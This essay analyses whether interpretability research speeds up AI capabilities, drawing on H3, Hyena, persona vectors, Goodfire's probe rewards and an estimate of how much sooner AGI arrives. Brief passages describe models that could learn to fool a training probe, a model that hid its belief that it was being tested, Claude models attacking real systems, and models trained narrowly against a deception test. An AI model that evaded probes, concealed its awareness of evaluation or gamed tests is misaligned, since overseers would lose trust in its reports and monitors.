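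The larger tests are harder to interpret. On the Pile, a public text collection, a 2.7-billion-parameter hybrid had a perplexity of 5.4, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, an open transformer of the same size. A different team had trained GPT-Neo, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of the architecture.

Some of H3's other gains did not come from interpretability. The hybrids could generate text up to 2.4 times faster than transformers because a state space model needs only its current state, not the whole text so far. Fu and colleagues also wrote FlashConv, a program that better fits the calculation to the hardware, and said it was critical for training the billion-parameter models.

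Some of the ideas behind H3 came from outside Anthropic. Fu and colleagues say the general form of the layer comes from linear attention, an earlier variant of attention that needs less computation. They trace the recall test to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others, published six years before the work on induction heads. Olsson and colleagues added a reason to think that such a simple test would predict performance on real language.

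### Hyena

The second paper, *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023), went further and replaced attention entirely with two alternating operations. The first is a long convolution, a weighted sum of all the earlier tokens in which the weights depend on how far back each token is. A small network generates the weights, so the model doesn't need more parameters to process a longer text. The second operation multiplies the result by numbers computed from the text, so what the layer does depends on its input.

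Poli and colleagues made the induction and recall tests harder by using more possible tokens and much longer sequences. A test with ten possible tokens shows whether a design can do recall at all, but good and mediocre designs can both pass it. On sequences of 131,000 tokens, Hyena got 97.2% right and H3 got 0.6%. The researchers used the tests to choose among several ways of generating the convolution weights, and found that the tests ranked designs in the same order as performance on the Pile did.

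That last result is probably interpretability's most useful contribution. Training a language model to compare two designs takes a lot of compute, and these tests take very little. Engineers still choose among designs by score, but they now have a score that takes less compute to get and that they have some reason to trust.

The gains in language were modest. With 355 million parameters, Hyena nearly matched a transformer's perplexity (9.2 against 9.1) and used 18% less computation in training, which Poli and colleagues round to 20%. At the smaller size they tested, it saved almost no computation. On texts of about 8,000 tokens, Hyena was twice as fast as a highly optimised version of attention, and at 64,000 tokens it was 100 times as fast, but attention was faster below roughly 4,000 tokens.

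### Whether the designs lasted

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023) presented H3 as the first real example of a danger that had been mostly theoretical. It noted that the Hyena team had thanked researchers who study the mechanisms of transformers and had said the work would not have been possible without them. But it predicted that neither H3 nor Hyena would shorten timelines much.

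Chan replied that capabilities researchers had credited interpretability before, but as far as he knew, none of those claims had led to a real advance, especially not one that persisted as models grew. He connected this to Sutton's bitter lesson, since most attempts to build extra structure into networks stop helping at scale. When someone asked which structures besides attention had been exceptions, he named connections that let a signal skip layers, better ways of marking each token's position, and layer normalisation, all of which became standard in large models.

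Chan didn't take the record as proof of safety. Because so few advances last, each failure is weak evidence about the next attempt, and a single success could have a very large effect.

Three years on, his prediction looks partly right. No leading model is known to use H3 or Hyena as published, but the line of work continued. In December 2023 Tri Dao, who had co-led H3, and Albert Gu introduced Mamba, a state space model whose input determines what it keeps in memory. Mamba built on the H3 layer, and they used an induction test to show that it worked. In 2024 AI21 released Jamba, which has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in 2025, has one attention layer for every three layers that need less computation. A descendant of Hyena, combined with some attention, became the basis of Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter DNA model that can process a million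 letters at a time.

Some of this did survive scaling, mostly where inputs are long and attention needs a lot of compute. It is less clear how much credit interpretability deserves. Qwen3-Next's more efficient layers come mainly from separate research on linear attention, which began well before the work on induction heads. Researchers were already developing state space models for language before Olsson's paper, and companies had an obvious financial reason to make long texts cheaper to process. The Gated State Spaces hybrid shows that an engineer could reach nearly the same perplexity by keeping a little attention, without knowing what it was for.

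However, developers of such layers still routinely compare designs on recall tests, and they trust these tests partly because of the work on induction heads. Interpretability seems to have improved researchers' search for more efficient architectures and perhaps brought the results forward by some months. It's hard to argue for a larger effect from the published record.

### Using interpretability during training

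The designs of H3 and Hyena drew on a finding about transformers in general. Since 2025, researchers have tried to look inside a particular model and use what they see to decide what it learns, which is closer to Olah's original hope.

One approach is to choose training data this way. In 2025 Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues, in a project supported by Anthropic, introduced persona vectors. They had a model answer questions under instructions to show a trait, such as flattery, and again under instructions to avoid it. They recorded the model's internal activity both times and subtracted one average from the other:

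v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

The result is a direction inside the model that corresponds to the trait. If a training example would push the model along that direction, fine-tuning on it is likely to strengthen the trait, so a developer can drop the example. The method found some problematic examples that another language model had missed when screening the text.

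The same vector can also shape training. Chen and colleagues added v to the model's activity while fine-tuning it on flawed data, then removed it afterwards. Because v already pushes the model towards flattery, the model doesn't need to change its weights in that direction to fit the data. Training normally and subtracting v when people use the model also reduced the trait, but it tended to lower scores on MMLU, a large set of academic questions. Adding v during training preserved more of the model's general ability.

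These experiments concerned flattery, malice and made-up facts in models with seven or eight billion parameters. They protected the models' general capabilities from a side effect of changing behaviour, but didn't raise those capabilities above their starting level.

Goodfire has used interpretability to supply training rewards. Its researchers trained a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether the model is making something up. They then rewarded the model for answers that the probe rated as sound. A model trained this way could learn to fool the probe instead of becoming more reliable, so Goodfire ran the probe on a copy of the original model that training couldn't change. The company says the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect made-up claims in the trained model.

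In the paper that followed, Goodfire reported that a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 became 58% less likely to hallucinate, while its scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. This is a large improvement in one specific behaviour. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's terms, a model can become more truthful without gaining knowledge, by withdrawing uncertain claims. The commercial effect could still be considerable, since many businesses avoid language models because of hallucinations. RLHF similarly made models much more useful without adding much to their knowledge.

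Goodfire's larger plan, to let developers choose which parts of an update a model keeps, would affect general capabilities more. To split up an update, it gives each feature, or recognisable pattern of activity, a score:

score = average over tokens of a × (d · g)

Here a is how strongly the feature is active, d is its direction inside the model, and g is the slope of the loss with respect to the model's activity. Suppose a feature for talking like a pirate is active at a strength of 2 on some token, and the slope along its direction is −0.3. The score for that token is 2 × −0.3 = −0.6. The score is negative because the loss would fall if the feature were stronger, so training will tend to strengthen it.

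If interpretability tools worked well enough, a teacher could tell a model in a sentence what was wrong with an answer, and the developer could turn that sentence into a change in the right part of the network. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores the answer with a single number and discards the explanation. Using the explanation would let models learn much more from each example, which would make them more capable at almost everything.

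But Goodfire says its present methods shape only relatively simple behaviours. It also admits that a developer could fix the pirate problem with ordinary methods, such as training on pairs of answers with and without the pirate talk. The new method has to beat these alternatives on a task developers care about, at a reasonable cost. One commenter on *goodfire and training on interpretability* objects that it can work only if developers correctly understand every part of the update, since unwanted learning will otherwise move to the parts they don't understand.

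There has also been some progress on faster testing. In November 2026 OpenAI let four outside organisations examine its models and training from within the company. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's main task is to monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI presents this as part of an assessment of alignment and safeguards, but a bug that makes a model behave badly may also make it less capable, and engineers will presumably fix it either way. Nobody has published a figure for how much time such monitoring saves.

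### What the companies hoped for and where they put their effort

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei predicted that researchers would probably have a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He set Anthropic the goal of detecting most problems in its models by 2027. The scan would reveal dishonesty, a desire for power and weaknesses in a model's safeguards. It would also show the model's "cognitive strengths and weaknesses", which an engineer would want to know when building a better one.

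He reported real progress, but it was far from this. His company had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, and he thought even a small one might contain a billion. He acknowledged a remaining gap between theory and practical use. His commercial argument for interpretability was also fairly narrow. He expected Anthropic to gain an advantage in industries that need explanations for decisions, such as mortgage lending. He didn't claim that interpretability had made Anthropic's models more capable.

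Much of the field then became less ambitious. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) recounts that features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague, and that different teams got different maps of the same model. When researchers used these maps for practical tasks such as detecting lies, simpler methods generally did as well or better. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving particular safety problems.

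Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within 18 months. The change is urgent because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people can't rely on reading their reasoning. Claude models have also attacked real computer systems, and researchers need to find out why.

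The tools the team now favours are mainly useful for checking models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. Leaving out something important makes the reconstruction worse, so training pushes the first copy to write informative descriptions. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, although they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

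This change makes these teams less likely to achieve the kind of deliberate design Olah described soon. A description of what a model is thinking can show researchers that it suspects it is being tested, but not which layers to add or how to train the next model with less computing power.

An important sign in the other direction came in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of Goodfire announced that neurons in modern language models are much easier to understand than researchers had believed. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neuron poles, meaning the positive or negative activity of a single neuron, have one main function. Some OpenAI staff compared the announcement to the great moments in the history of science. In *I Can See Everything*, Mowshowitz calls the result important but oversold, and notes that several interpretability researchers were calmer about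 it. If the result holds up, it may be possible after all to read whole networks, and with that to design them.

### Two readings of a thin record

Judging from published work, interpretability has improved the capabilities of leading models very little. This could mean that it doesn't help with capabilities, or that it hasn't been good enough to help with anything.

Hobbhahn and Chan thought the second explanation likely and warned that the situation could change once interpretability caught up with the most advanced models. Lucius Bushnaq, quoted in their post, thought researchers had barely begun to understand networks. He estimated that alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand that was about as good as GPT-2, and he expected anyone who could do that to find massive improvements too. Neel Nanda agreed that interpretability had done little for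 either alignment or model improvement because people weren't yet good at it. The two benefits may not increase together, but if they do, interpretability's small contribution to better models so far is no reason to expect it to stay small.

In 2023, the lack of important capability gains from interpretability couldn't distinguish the two explanations. You would almost certainly see no such gains whether interpretability can't help capabilities or was merely too weak at the time. If you had thought the two explanations equally likely, you should still have thought them about equally likely after finding no gains.

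The evidence from 2026 is more informative, because interpretability is now somewhat useful for safety. If it were equally useful for capabilities, you might expect to see some general gains by now. Suppose the chance of still seeing none is 60% in that case, and 95% if interpretability can't help capabilities. Starting from even odds, the probability that it can't help rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or about 61%. These numbers are only illustrative, but the evidence shifts the balance modestly.

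Even that may be an overstatement. Companies have good reason to keep quiet about anything that improves their models, but they are happy to publish methods for catching a model misbehaving. The published record would then suggest that interpretability helps more with catching misbehavior than with improving models, even if it helped equally with both.

H3 also fits neither explanation very well. Olsson and colleagues had a rough account of one mechanism, backed by strong evidence only in small models, and it was enough to help people design a new layer. So interpretability can help capabilities without being very advanced. The account seems to have helped because it described an operation that any good language model needs, and people building a different architecture could test for it. Persona vectors and Goodfire's probe depend on much better tools, but they concern how a particular model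 behaves, and the gains have been in behaviour.

This resembles the distinction Steven Byrnes drew in 2019 between understanding a trained model and understanding why an architecture works. If so, what researchers study is probably a better guide to the effect on general capabilities than how good their tools are. Most interpretability research at the largest companies now concerns what particular models are thinking and why they misbehave, so its effect on general capabilities should stay small while that remains true. A general discovery about how networks store and combine concepts would be more likely to lead to new designs. Hobbhahn and Chan thought a breakthrough of that kind could cut the cost of running transformers by a factor of ten. Goodfire's plan to control what a model learns from each example could also have a broad effect if it eventually works for more than simple behaviours.

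## What changes when capabilities are not the aim

Olsson's team studied induction heads without trying to build a better transformer, and most alignment researchers aren't trying to make models more capable either. You'd expect them to advance capabilities less than people who work on that full time. The intent factor measures how much less:

intent factor = capability gain from a year's work with another aim / capability gain from a year's work aimed at capabilities

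Suppose an engineer spends a year trying to improve models and brings AGI forward by ten hours, including the effect of other people using her results. An equally able researcher spends the year studying deception and brings it forward by one hour. The intent factor for his work is the ratio of the two, 0.1. It would be zero if nobody could use his findings to build a better model, and above 1 if his findings were more useful for that purpose than what engineers usually find.

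The comparison holds skill constant. If both people were twice as able, they might bring AGI forward by 20 hours and two hours, and the factor would still be 0.1. The number of researchers doesn't affect the factor either, although a hundred such safety researchers would bring AGI forward by a hundred hours. Correcting separately for replaceability would shrink the safety researcher's one hour to 24 minutes if others would soon have produced 60% of his effect anyway.

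Arguments about how much safety research advances capabilities often mix researchers' intent with other factors. Christiano, defending his work on RLHF, wrote that safety research should account for a small part of capabilities progress because safety researchers are few, aren't focused on speeding it up, and work in a field where each extra person adds less. Only the second reason concerns intent. A commenter objected that capabilities progress is easier than alignment progress. Christiano replied that this would increase the effect of both groups, so it would not obviously change the ratio between them.

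The neglect multiplier needs similar care. If reasoning about models is neglected, the fair comparison is between a safety researcher and someone who does the same kind of reasoning to improve models. Using an average engineer instead would count the advantage of neglected work twice.

### Why the factor might be small

In the discussion under *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a commenter who appears to be the alignment researcher Mark Xu argued that people probably won't get more "oomph" out of stochastic gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, unless they are trying to. Improving the algorithm is hard, and many people are already working on it. He said he would expect equally little from people proving theorems about machine learning, so he wasn't claiming that interpretability is unusually safe.

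Aiming for capabilities can make a large difference to a model's benchmark score. Suppose changes to the model lower its score by one point on average, and their effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. An engineer who tries 100 changes and keeps the one with the highest score will gain about 1.5 points on average. A safety researcher who makes a single change for some other reason will lose one point on average, and has a 16% chance of improving the score.

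An engineer working by trial and error improves a model only because she can try many changes and keep the ones that score best. People who aren't aiming at capabilities usually don't select results this way, so the more deep learning depends on trial and error, the less likely safety researchers are to improve models by accident. This is a problem for the argument that safety researchers speed up AI. The argument assumes that progress depends on trial and error, which makes insight look valuable, but the same assumption is a reason to expect few improvements from people who aren't looking for them.

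Researchers who find an improvement also have to tune it, check that it works in larger models and make it run quickly. Olah's team suggested adding neurons for three-dimensional geometry, but didn't spend months trying to make the idea outperform the alternatives. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used broadly similar methods and did carry the work through to a better model. In 2013 they developed a way to see what each layer of an image classifier responded to, noticed that the early layers were missing some kinds of detail, and changed those layers. Christopher Potts of Stanford, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits the method with producing a state-of-the-art classifier.

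Safety researchers may also choose not to publish a finding. Olah reported that by March 2023 Anthropic treated no research area as automatically safe to publish. It weighed the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI, and formally reviewed difficult cases. He thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company regarded as safe, so outsiders can't judge how strict the policy was. Withholding a paper from the public also doesn't stop engineers at the same company from using it.

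### Why it might be larger

Xu thought that researchers who have decided not to work specifically towards capabilities probably needn't worry in advance about side effects. A commenter, apparently Oliver Habryka, objected that much interpretability research comes from people who have made no such decision. He said Anthropic published the most interpretability research and plainly also wanted better models. Another commenter replied that this didn't seem true of Anthropic's interpretability team, and that Xu's condition was weaker than trying not to advance capabilities.

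Someone can meet Xu's condition and still have a fairly large effect. A safety researcher who doesn't care either way about capabilities will publish a trick that makes training cheaper if she happens to find one, while one who wants to avoid speeding up AI may not. The intent factor will be higher for the researcher who publishes.

Habryka's main historical example was nuclear physics. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium while studying what uranium turned into when neutrons hit it. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split. None of them was trying to make a weapon, but the United States tested an atomic bomb less than seven years later. The people who built it had read the physics with a different purpose, and the government gave them a workforce of more than 100,000.

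Xu drew a different lesson from the same history. He thought physicists were right to keep quiet when they had a specific reason to expect a bomb, but that holding back physics in general, because someone might somehow use it in a bomb, would have achieved almost nothing. Research on graphite was a case where they had a specific reason. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues in New York not to publish measurements showing that very pure graphite could slow neutrons without absorbing too many of them. German physicists tested less pure graphite, judged it unsuitable and relied on heavy water, which was scarce.

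The discovery of fission shows that research with another aim can have enormous effects. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, because people remember it for leading to the bomb, and most physics papers of the 1930s led to nothing of the kind. AI also differs from 1930s physics in that thousands of engineers are already looking for better ways to train models. A safety researcher who finds an improvement may add little, because those engineers may well have found it first. If they haven't, they can start using it within days.

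Habryka's other example was the writer Gwern Branwen, who didn't seem to be trying to advance capabilities. But Habryka had talked to several deep learning researchers who called Gwern's writing influential. Xu doubted that Gwern accounted for more than 1% of the variation in capabilities, or probably even 0.1%. Habryka answered that almost no individual accounts for as much as 0.1%.

Xu's figure of 0.1% isn't negligible if you read it as a share of the time to AGI. On a five-year timeline, it is nearly two days, not far below Christiano's guess of a few days for all his work at OpenAI. But the evidence about Gwern is what some researchers told Habryka, and people who call a writer influential may have reached the same views without reading that writer. Xu and Habryka disagreed less about the combined effect of many people. Habryka thought publication norms could change the speed of capabilities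 progress by around 10%. Xu agreed that norms could matter a good deal but expected restrictive ones to hold back interpretability too much.

In the same discussion, Habryka guessed that Anthropic's interpretability researchers were under a lot of pressure to produce insights that would help the rest of the company. He thought the pressure came less from managers than from the researchers' wish to excite their colleagues, who he thought were most excited by work closely connected to better models. One commenter would have been surprised if managers chose projects for their effect on capabilities, and thought the team probably had nearly full autonomy, with the company influencing it mostly through hiring and culture. Another thought the team would be delighted to make networks much better understood without making them more capable, but that a possible capabilities advantage was surely part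 of why the company supported the team.

Nobody in the exchange offered evidence from inside the team. The team's turn towards near-term safety work in 2026 doesn't suggest that it has become an arm of capabilities research. But Habryka's mechanism is plausible and doesn't require anyone to abandon safety. A researcher with ten good safety projects in mind may start with the two her colleagues keep asking about.

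Status can have the same effect outside companies. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Neel Nanda wanted a field that values scientific understanding and doesn't treat a more capable model as the highest achievement. A mathematician at the University of Melbourne expected that the colleagues he recruited to interpretability would choose work useful for both alignment and capabilities, out of interest and for the prospect of recognition. He still wanted to recruit them, because they would otherwise publish capabilities papers. If such a person moves from work with a factor of 1 to work with a factor of 0.5, capabilities progress slows.

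### The reader's intent

An author decides what to study, how far to develop it and whether to publish, but readers may then use the finding for aims the author doesn't share. Hobbhahn and Chan point out that most people in machine learning either want more capable models or have careers that reward building them. A paper at a big conference will therefore reach more people who care about capabilities than people who care about alignment, although the alignment researchers may read it more carefully.

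Suppose each capabilities researcher who reads a finding has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning it into a better method, independently of the others. If 20 read it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 2%. If 2,000 read it, the chance is 86%. The author's reasons for doing the research aren't part of this calculation, though they may have affected the 1 in 1,000, because someone who cares about safety tends to choose subjects that are less useful for improving models.

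James Payor, another participant in the discussion, thought some excellent work was harmful to publish because of how others would use it. He admired Anthropic's research on the circuits inside transformers and was glad to have read it. Nanda replied that such papers draw many talented people into alignment research. Payor answered, in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, that they also inspire people to improve architectures, as with Hyena. He expected capabilities to gain more than alignment, because improving a model seems easier than understanding it and attracts more people and money. He preferred invitation-only workshops, and wondered about a site where researchers could choose their readers and have them sign a promise not to use the work for capabilities.

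Potts's list of useful interpretability findings gives some idea of how common uptake is. Besides the 2013 classifier, it includes BASED, another efficient architecture that drew on induction heads, and an improvement to image transformers. Researchers found that these transformers were using patches of empty background as scratch space, and gave them spare tokens, called registers, for this instead. But some of the work on the list came from people who set out to build better models. The list supports the claim that understanding helps those who look for improvements. Only the induction heads examples clearly show capabilities researchers using work done for safety.

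How much the researcher's aim matters therefore differs across the three routes to faster progress. When a safety researcher improves a model herself, the discount applies in full, because she has to notice the improvement, develop it and want to use it. When others build on what she publishes, her aim affects what she studies and whether she publishes, but their aim determines the rest.

An alignment researcher's aim makes little difference to capabilities if her work changes how the whole field works. A blogger known as 1a3orn compared interpretability tools to cars and software libraries, which improved because thousands of people used them, complained and made small changes. He imagined every engineer using a standard package to examine models and improve them based on what they saw. He acknowledged that this might bring capabilities forward by six months over five years. Those engineers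 would be trying to build better models, so the inventor's concern for safety is no reason to discount their gains.

### Three researchers

Suppose Maya is studying how a language model stores facts, and she notices that removing a third of the attention heads in some layers barely changes the loss. This might make the model noticeably cheaper to run, but she only records it in her notes and goes back to her question. If nobody else reads them, she has no effect on capabilities and her intent factor is close to zero. But at a large AI company, her notes may be in a shared folder that hundreds of engineers can search, or that the company's AI agents read while looking for ways to cut costs.

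Ines wants to predict when dangerous abilities will appear in training. She publishes a general account of how networks learn, which explains why they pick up some skills before others. Engineers might use it to order training data better or to stop unpromising runs early. Most such accounts will help nobody, but a few could help a great deal. If hers took her a year and has a 1% chance of being worth 50 years of an engineer's work, its expected intent factor is 0.5. With a 3% chance, the factor would be 1.5, and she would be expected to speed up AI more than if she had spent the year working on capabilities directly.

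She would find it hard to know which case she was in. One participant in the discussion expected, like Bushnaq, that the same understanding would serve both alignment and capabilities, and thought researchers would often learn only years after publication which of the two a finding had helped more. Hobbhahn and Chan also warn that publishing five minor results without harm does not show that a major one is safe to publish.

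Ruth publishes a test that detects when a model is deceiving its users. Thousands of engineers read it, nearly all of whom work on capabilities. They can use it to check their models, but it does little to help them make a model better at mathematics or cheaper to train. Her intent factor is therefore low even though uptake is high. This is due to the test's subject, so the factor would be low even if she had written the test purely to impress an employer. A reliable test could still speed up AI indirectly by helping a company sell its models.

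Hobbhahn and Chan also consider detection methods less risky for capabilities than foundational insights, but they describe another danger, which they call leaking the alignment test set. If developers train models against Ruth's test, the models may learn to avoid only the kinds of deception it covers. The test would then be less useful for predicting how they will behave in use. This would harm alignment without advancing capabilities, so the intent factor doesn't capture it.

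The discount for Ines should be small and very uncertain, because her subject is general and her readers have other aims. Of the three, her work also looks most like the deliberate design that Olah hoped for. Asking only whether each of them cared about safety would lead to the same discount for all three.

### Who ends up doing the risky work

Christiano accepts that people are likely to underestimate the risks of their own work, partly because they are attached to it and partly because whoever worries least about a risk is most likely to go ahead. Suppose ten safety researchers think of the same project, and each has an independent 10% chance of badly underestimating the danger and going ahead. Nine might well decline, but there is about a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead.

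The caution of a typical safety researcher is a poor guide to how the riskiest findings will be handled. A survey might show that most safety researchers would withhold a large efficiency gain, while the few who publish general theories of learning mostly don't think such theories are dangerous. For work on these theories, the intent factor should be higher than the attitudes of the whole field would suggest.

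Christiano thinks this is a good reason for outside oversight, and for researchers to stay open to arguments that they have underestimated a risk. Internal review at an AI company only partly meets that need, because the reviewers' employer profits from better models. Stephen Casper suggests that only people who stand to gain nothing financially from risky work should do it, if anyone does. Few interpretability researchers at the largest companies could meet that condition, since they usually own shares in their employer.

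## Estimating the size of the effect

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano expects safety research to cause only a small part of capabilities progress, because safety researchers are few, have other aims and work in a field with diminishing returns. He accepts that the details of a particular case can prove this wrong, but thinks safety researchers who believe the effect is large mostly don't engage with those details realistically.

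As Christiano told a commenter, this holds even if capabilities are easy to advance, because both groups then have a larger effect. Suppose capabilities researchers bring AGI forward by 1,000 days and safety researchers by ten. If improvements were twice as easy to find, the numbers would be 2,000 and 20, and safety research would still account for about 1% of the total. The intent factor, and therefore the share, would rise if safety researchers who can't make headway on alignment drifted towards work that gives quick, visible results.

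### A simple model

A simple model can quantify Christiano's reasons, but it is only illustrative because several of its inputs are guesses. In the model, the speed of capabilities progress is proportional to R^λ, where R is the total research input and λ measures how quickly returns diminish. Doubling the input would double the speed if λ were 1, but would raise it by only 41% if λ were 0.5.

Safety researchers add a fraction δ to the input:

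δ = relative headcount × relative skill × intent factor × neglect multiplier

Relative headcount is the number of safety researchers divided by the number of capabilities researchers, and relative skill compares the two groups' average ability. The neglect multiplier here compares an extra hour of reasoning about models with an extra hour of ordinary capabilities work, because λ already accounts for an extra hour being worth less than an average hour.

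Other people would have produced a share r of the effect soon anyway, which is its replaceability. When δ is small, this leaves

speed-up ≈ λ × δ × (1 − r)

Suppose there are two safety researchers for every 100 capabilities researchers, and the two groups are equally skilled. With an intent factor of 0.1 and a neglect multiplier of 5,

δ = 0.02 × 1 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.01

If λ and r are both 0.5, the speed-up is 0.25%. Over ten years, or 3,650 days, AGI would arrive about nine days sooner.

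This estimate covers improvements that safety researchers make themselves and those that other people make using their findings. It leaves out the extra revenue and investment that better-behaved models bring in. That omission could matter as much as everything in the estimate, since Christiano guessed that the extra investment ChatGPT attracted might bring AGI forward by a week or two.

The model also treats all progress as the result of research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* attributes AI progress mainly to better software and more computing power. If half the progress towards AGI comes from companies buying more chips, and safety findings don't affect how many they buy, the estimate falls from nine days to four or five.

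### Counting the researchers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 67 active organisations with about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety, and finds that this workforce has grown by about 21% a year. At that rate, there would be about 730 people in 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that the data company Zeki found 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. Dividing 730 by 20,900 gives a ratio of 3.5%.

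Both counts are rough. The safety figures are one person's guesses from staff pages, LinkedIn and published work. A commenter noticed that the author's estimates for past years kept rising in later versions, and inferred that the true current total might be 50% to 100% higher than the estimate. The author thought a change of method explained some of the rise. If the true total is double the estimate, the ratio is 7%. But Zeki's count covers only ten companies, and adding other companies and universities would lower the ratio.

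In the Mint column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Parmy Olson reports that the firm Glass.ai found 373 full-time safety staff among the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%. Glass.ai searched widely and even included people on temporary fellowships. The first three companies said the number was too low but declined to give their own. The 11,000 also includes people who do no research, so safety staff make up more than 3.4% of the technical workforce.

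These counts depend heavily on who qualifies as a safety researcher. Glass.ai found 119 at Anthropic, while *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives 40. Anthropic says even 119 "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing risks from advanced AI.

Published papers give a wider range. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts safety at about 2% of all AI research articles, using a broad definition and data up to 2023. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences, and found that the share about safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. However, a commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* points out that the leading companies rarely publish research that improves their best models, so papers make safety look like a larger share of the work than it is.

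The 2% in the worked example is at the low end of these figures. A ratio of 4% fits 2026 better and would double the nine days to 18. The ratio may not keep rising, though. Zeki says research and engineering hiring across the sector has grown by 23% a year since 2022, about as fast as the count of safety researchers. One commenter on the safety count thought the capabilities field was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If capabilities grew by 35% a year while safety grew by 21%, a ratio of 2% would fall to 0.7% in ten years. AI agents do a growing share of both kinds of research, so counts of people become a less reliable guide each year.

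The growth in safety papers also changes who the researchers are. Of 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text could be retrieved, the search found a link to one of the safety organisations or funders on the study's list for only 150. It missed some links, but most of these papers seem to come from people outside the group that debates whether to publish such work. These people may be less likely to withhold a finding for fear that it could speed up AI, which would raise the average intent factor as the headcount grows.

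### Skill and neglect

There is little evidence about relative skill. According to ETO, the average safety article has 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. That ratio is about 1.75, but it doesn't measure relative skill at building models, because safety researchers also cite each other. A relative skill of 1 is therefore a reasonable starting point for the whole field, but a poor guide to individuals. The people who trained GPT-3 were also safety researchers, and few engineers had as much effect.

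A neglect multiplier of 5 is deliberately generous, since the record of careful study supports one only somewhat above 1. Most safety researchers also do other things. Only about 120 of the 600 people in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* work at organisations that it classes under interpretability. If a fifth of safety researchers have a multiplier of 5 and the rest have a multiplier of 1, the average is

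0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8

and the nine days shrink to about three.

A higher neglect multiplier is also not enough on its own to support the argument. With an intent factor of 0.1, raising the multiplier from 1 to 5 still means that a typical safety researcher contributes only half as much to capabilities as an equally able person working on them directly.

### What an extra researcher adds

Returns to extra research input diminish because researchers duplicate each other's work and because some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes". *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) cites an analysis of many earlier estimates, which found that returns diminish fairly strongly. The evidence comes from research in general, so it supports a λ well below 1 but doesn't show that 0.5 is right for AI.

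AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate how much researchers and computing power each contribute to a company's research. They assume that companies divide their money efficiently between the two, so that computing power's share of research spending equals its share of the contribution. Whitfill cites a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on computing power for research in 2024, which makes computing power's share 59%. Ho and Whitfill's central guess for this share is about two thirds.

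On that guess, adding 1% more people with the same number of chips raises research input by only about a third of 1%. The exponent for people alone is then a third of 0.5, or about 0.17, which cuts the nine days to three.

Progress also gets harder as software improves, because people find the easier ideas first. Epoch AI uses a standard equation from the economics of growth:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

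Here A is how efficiently software uses computing power, E is research effort, θ is a constant, and β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as A rises. The simple model leaves out the part with β.

The ratio λ/β gives the lasting return to research effort. Epoch AI's best data come from the chess program Stockfish, whose developers measure how much each update improves its play. For Stockfish the ratio is about 0.83, so doubling the research effort eventually makes the program about 1.8 times as efficient. For the American economy as a whole, Epoch AI estimates a ratio of only about 0.25.

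Leaving out β matters a great deal when research is growing quickly. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025 imply that its research input roughly tripled each year. At that rate, input grows by 1% about every three days. If safety researchers always add 1% to the field's input, the field stays about three days ahead of where it would otherwise be. This lead doesn't grow over time, because once a discovery has been made early, nobody else can make it later. In the simple model, before any allowance for replaceability, the lead grows to 18 days after ten years.

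This correction overlaps with replaceability because both allow for ideas that other people would have found, so applying both in full would be wrong. The correction also depends on the growth continuing. If research input grew by only 23% a year, the lead would build up slowly towards about 18 days.

Christiano argues that if nobody had developed RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and spent less on it, then caught up quickly once they noticed. An initial delay would therefore delay AGI by less time. By the same reasoning, a speed-up in 2026 would shrink by the time AGI arrives.

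### Varying one input at a time

The table changes one input of the simple model at a time, starting from the nine-day example. Each cell gives the new value and how many days sooner AGI arrives over ten years.

| Input | In the example | Smaller effect | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative headcount | 2% | 1%: 5 days | 8%: 36 days |
| Relative skill | 1 | 0.5: 5 days | 3: 27 days |
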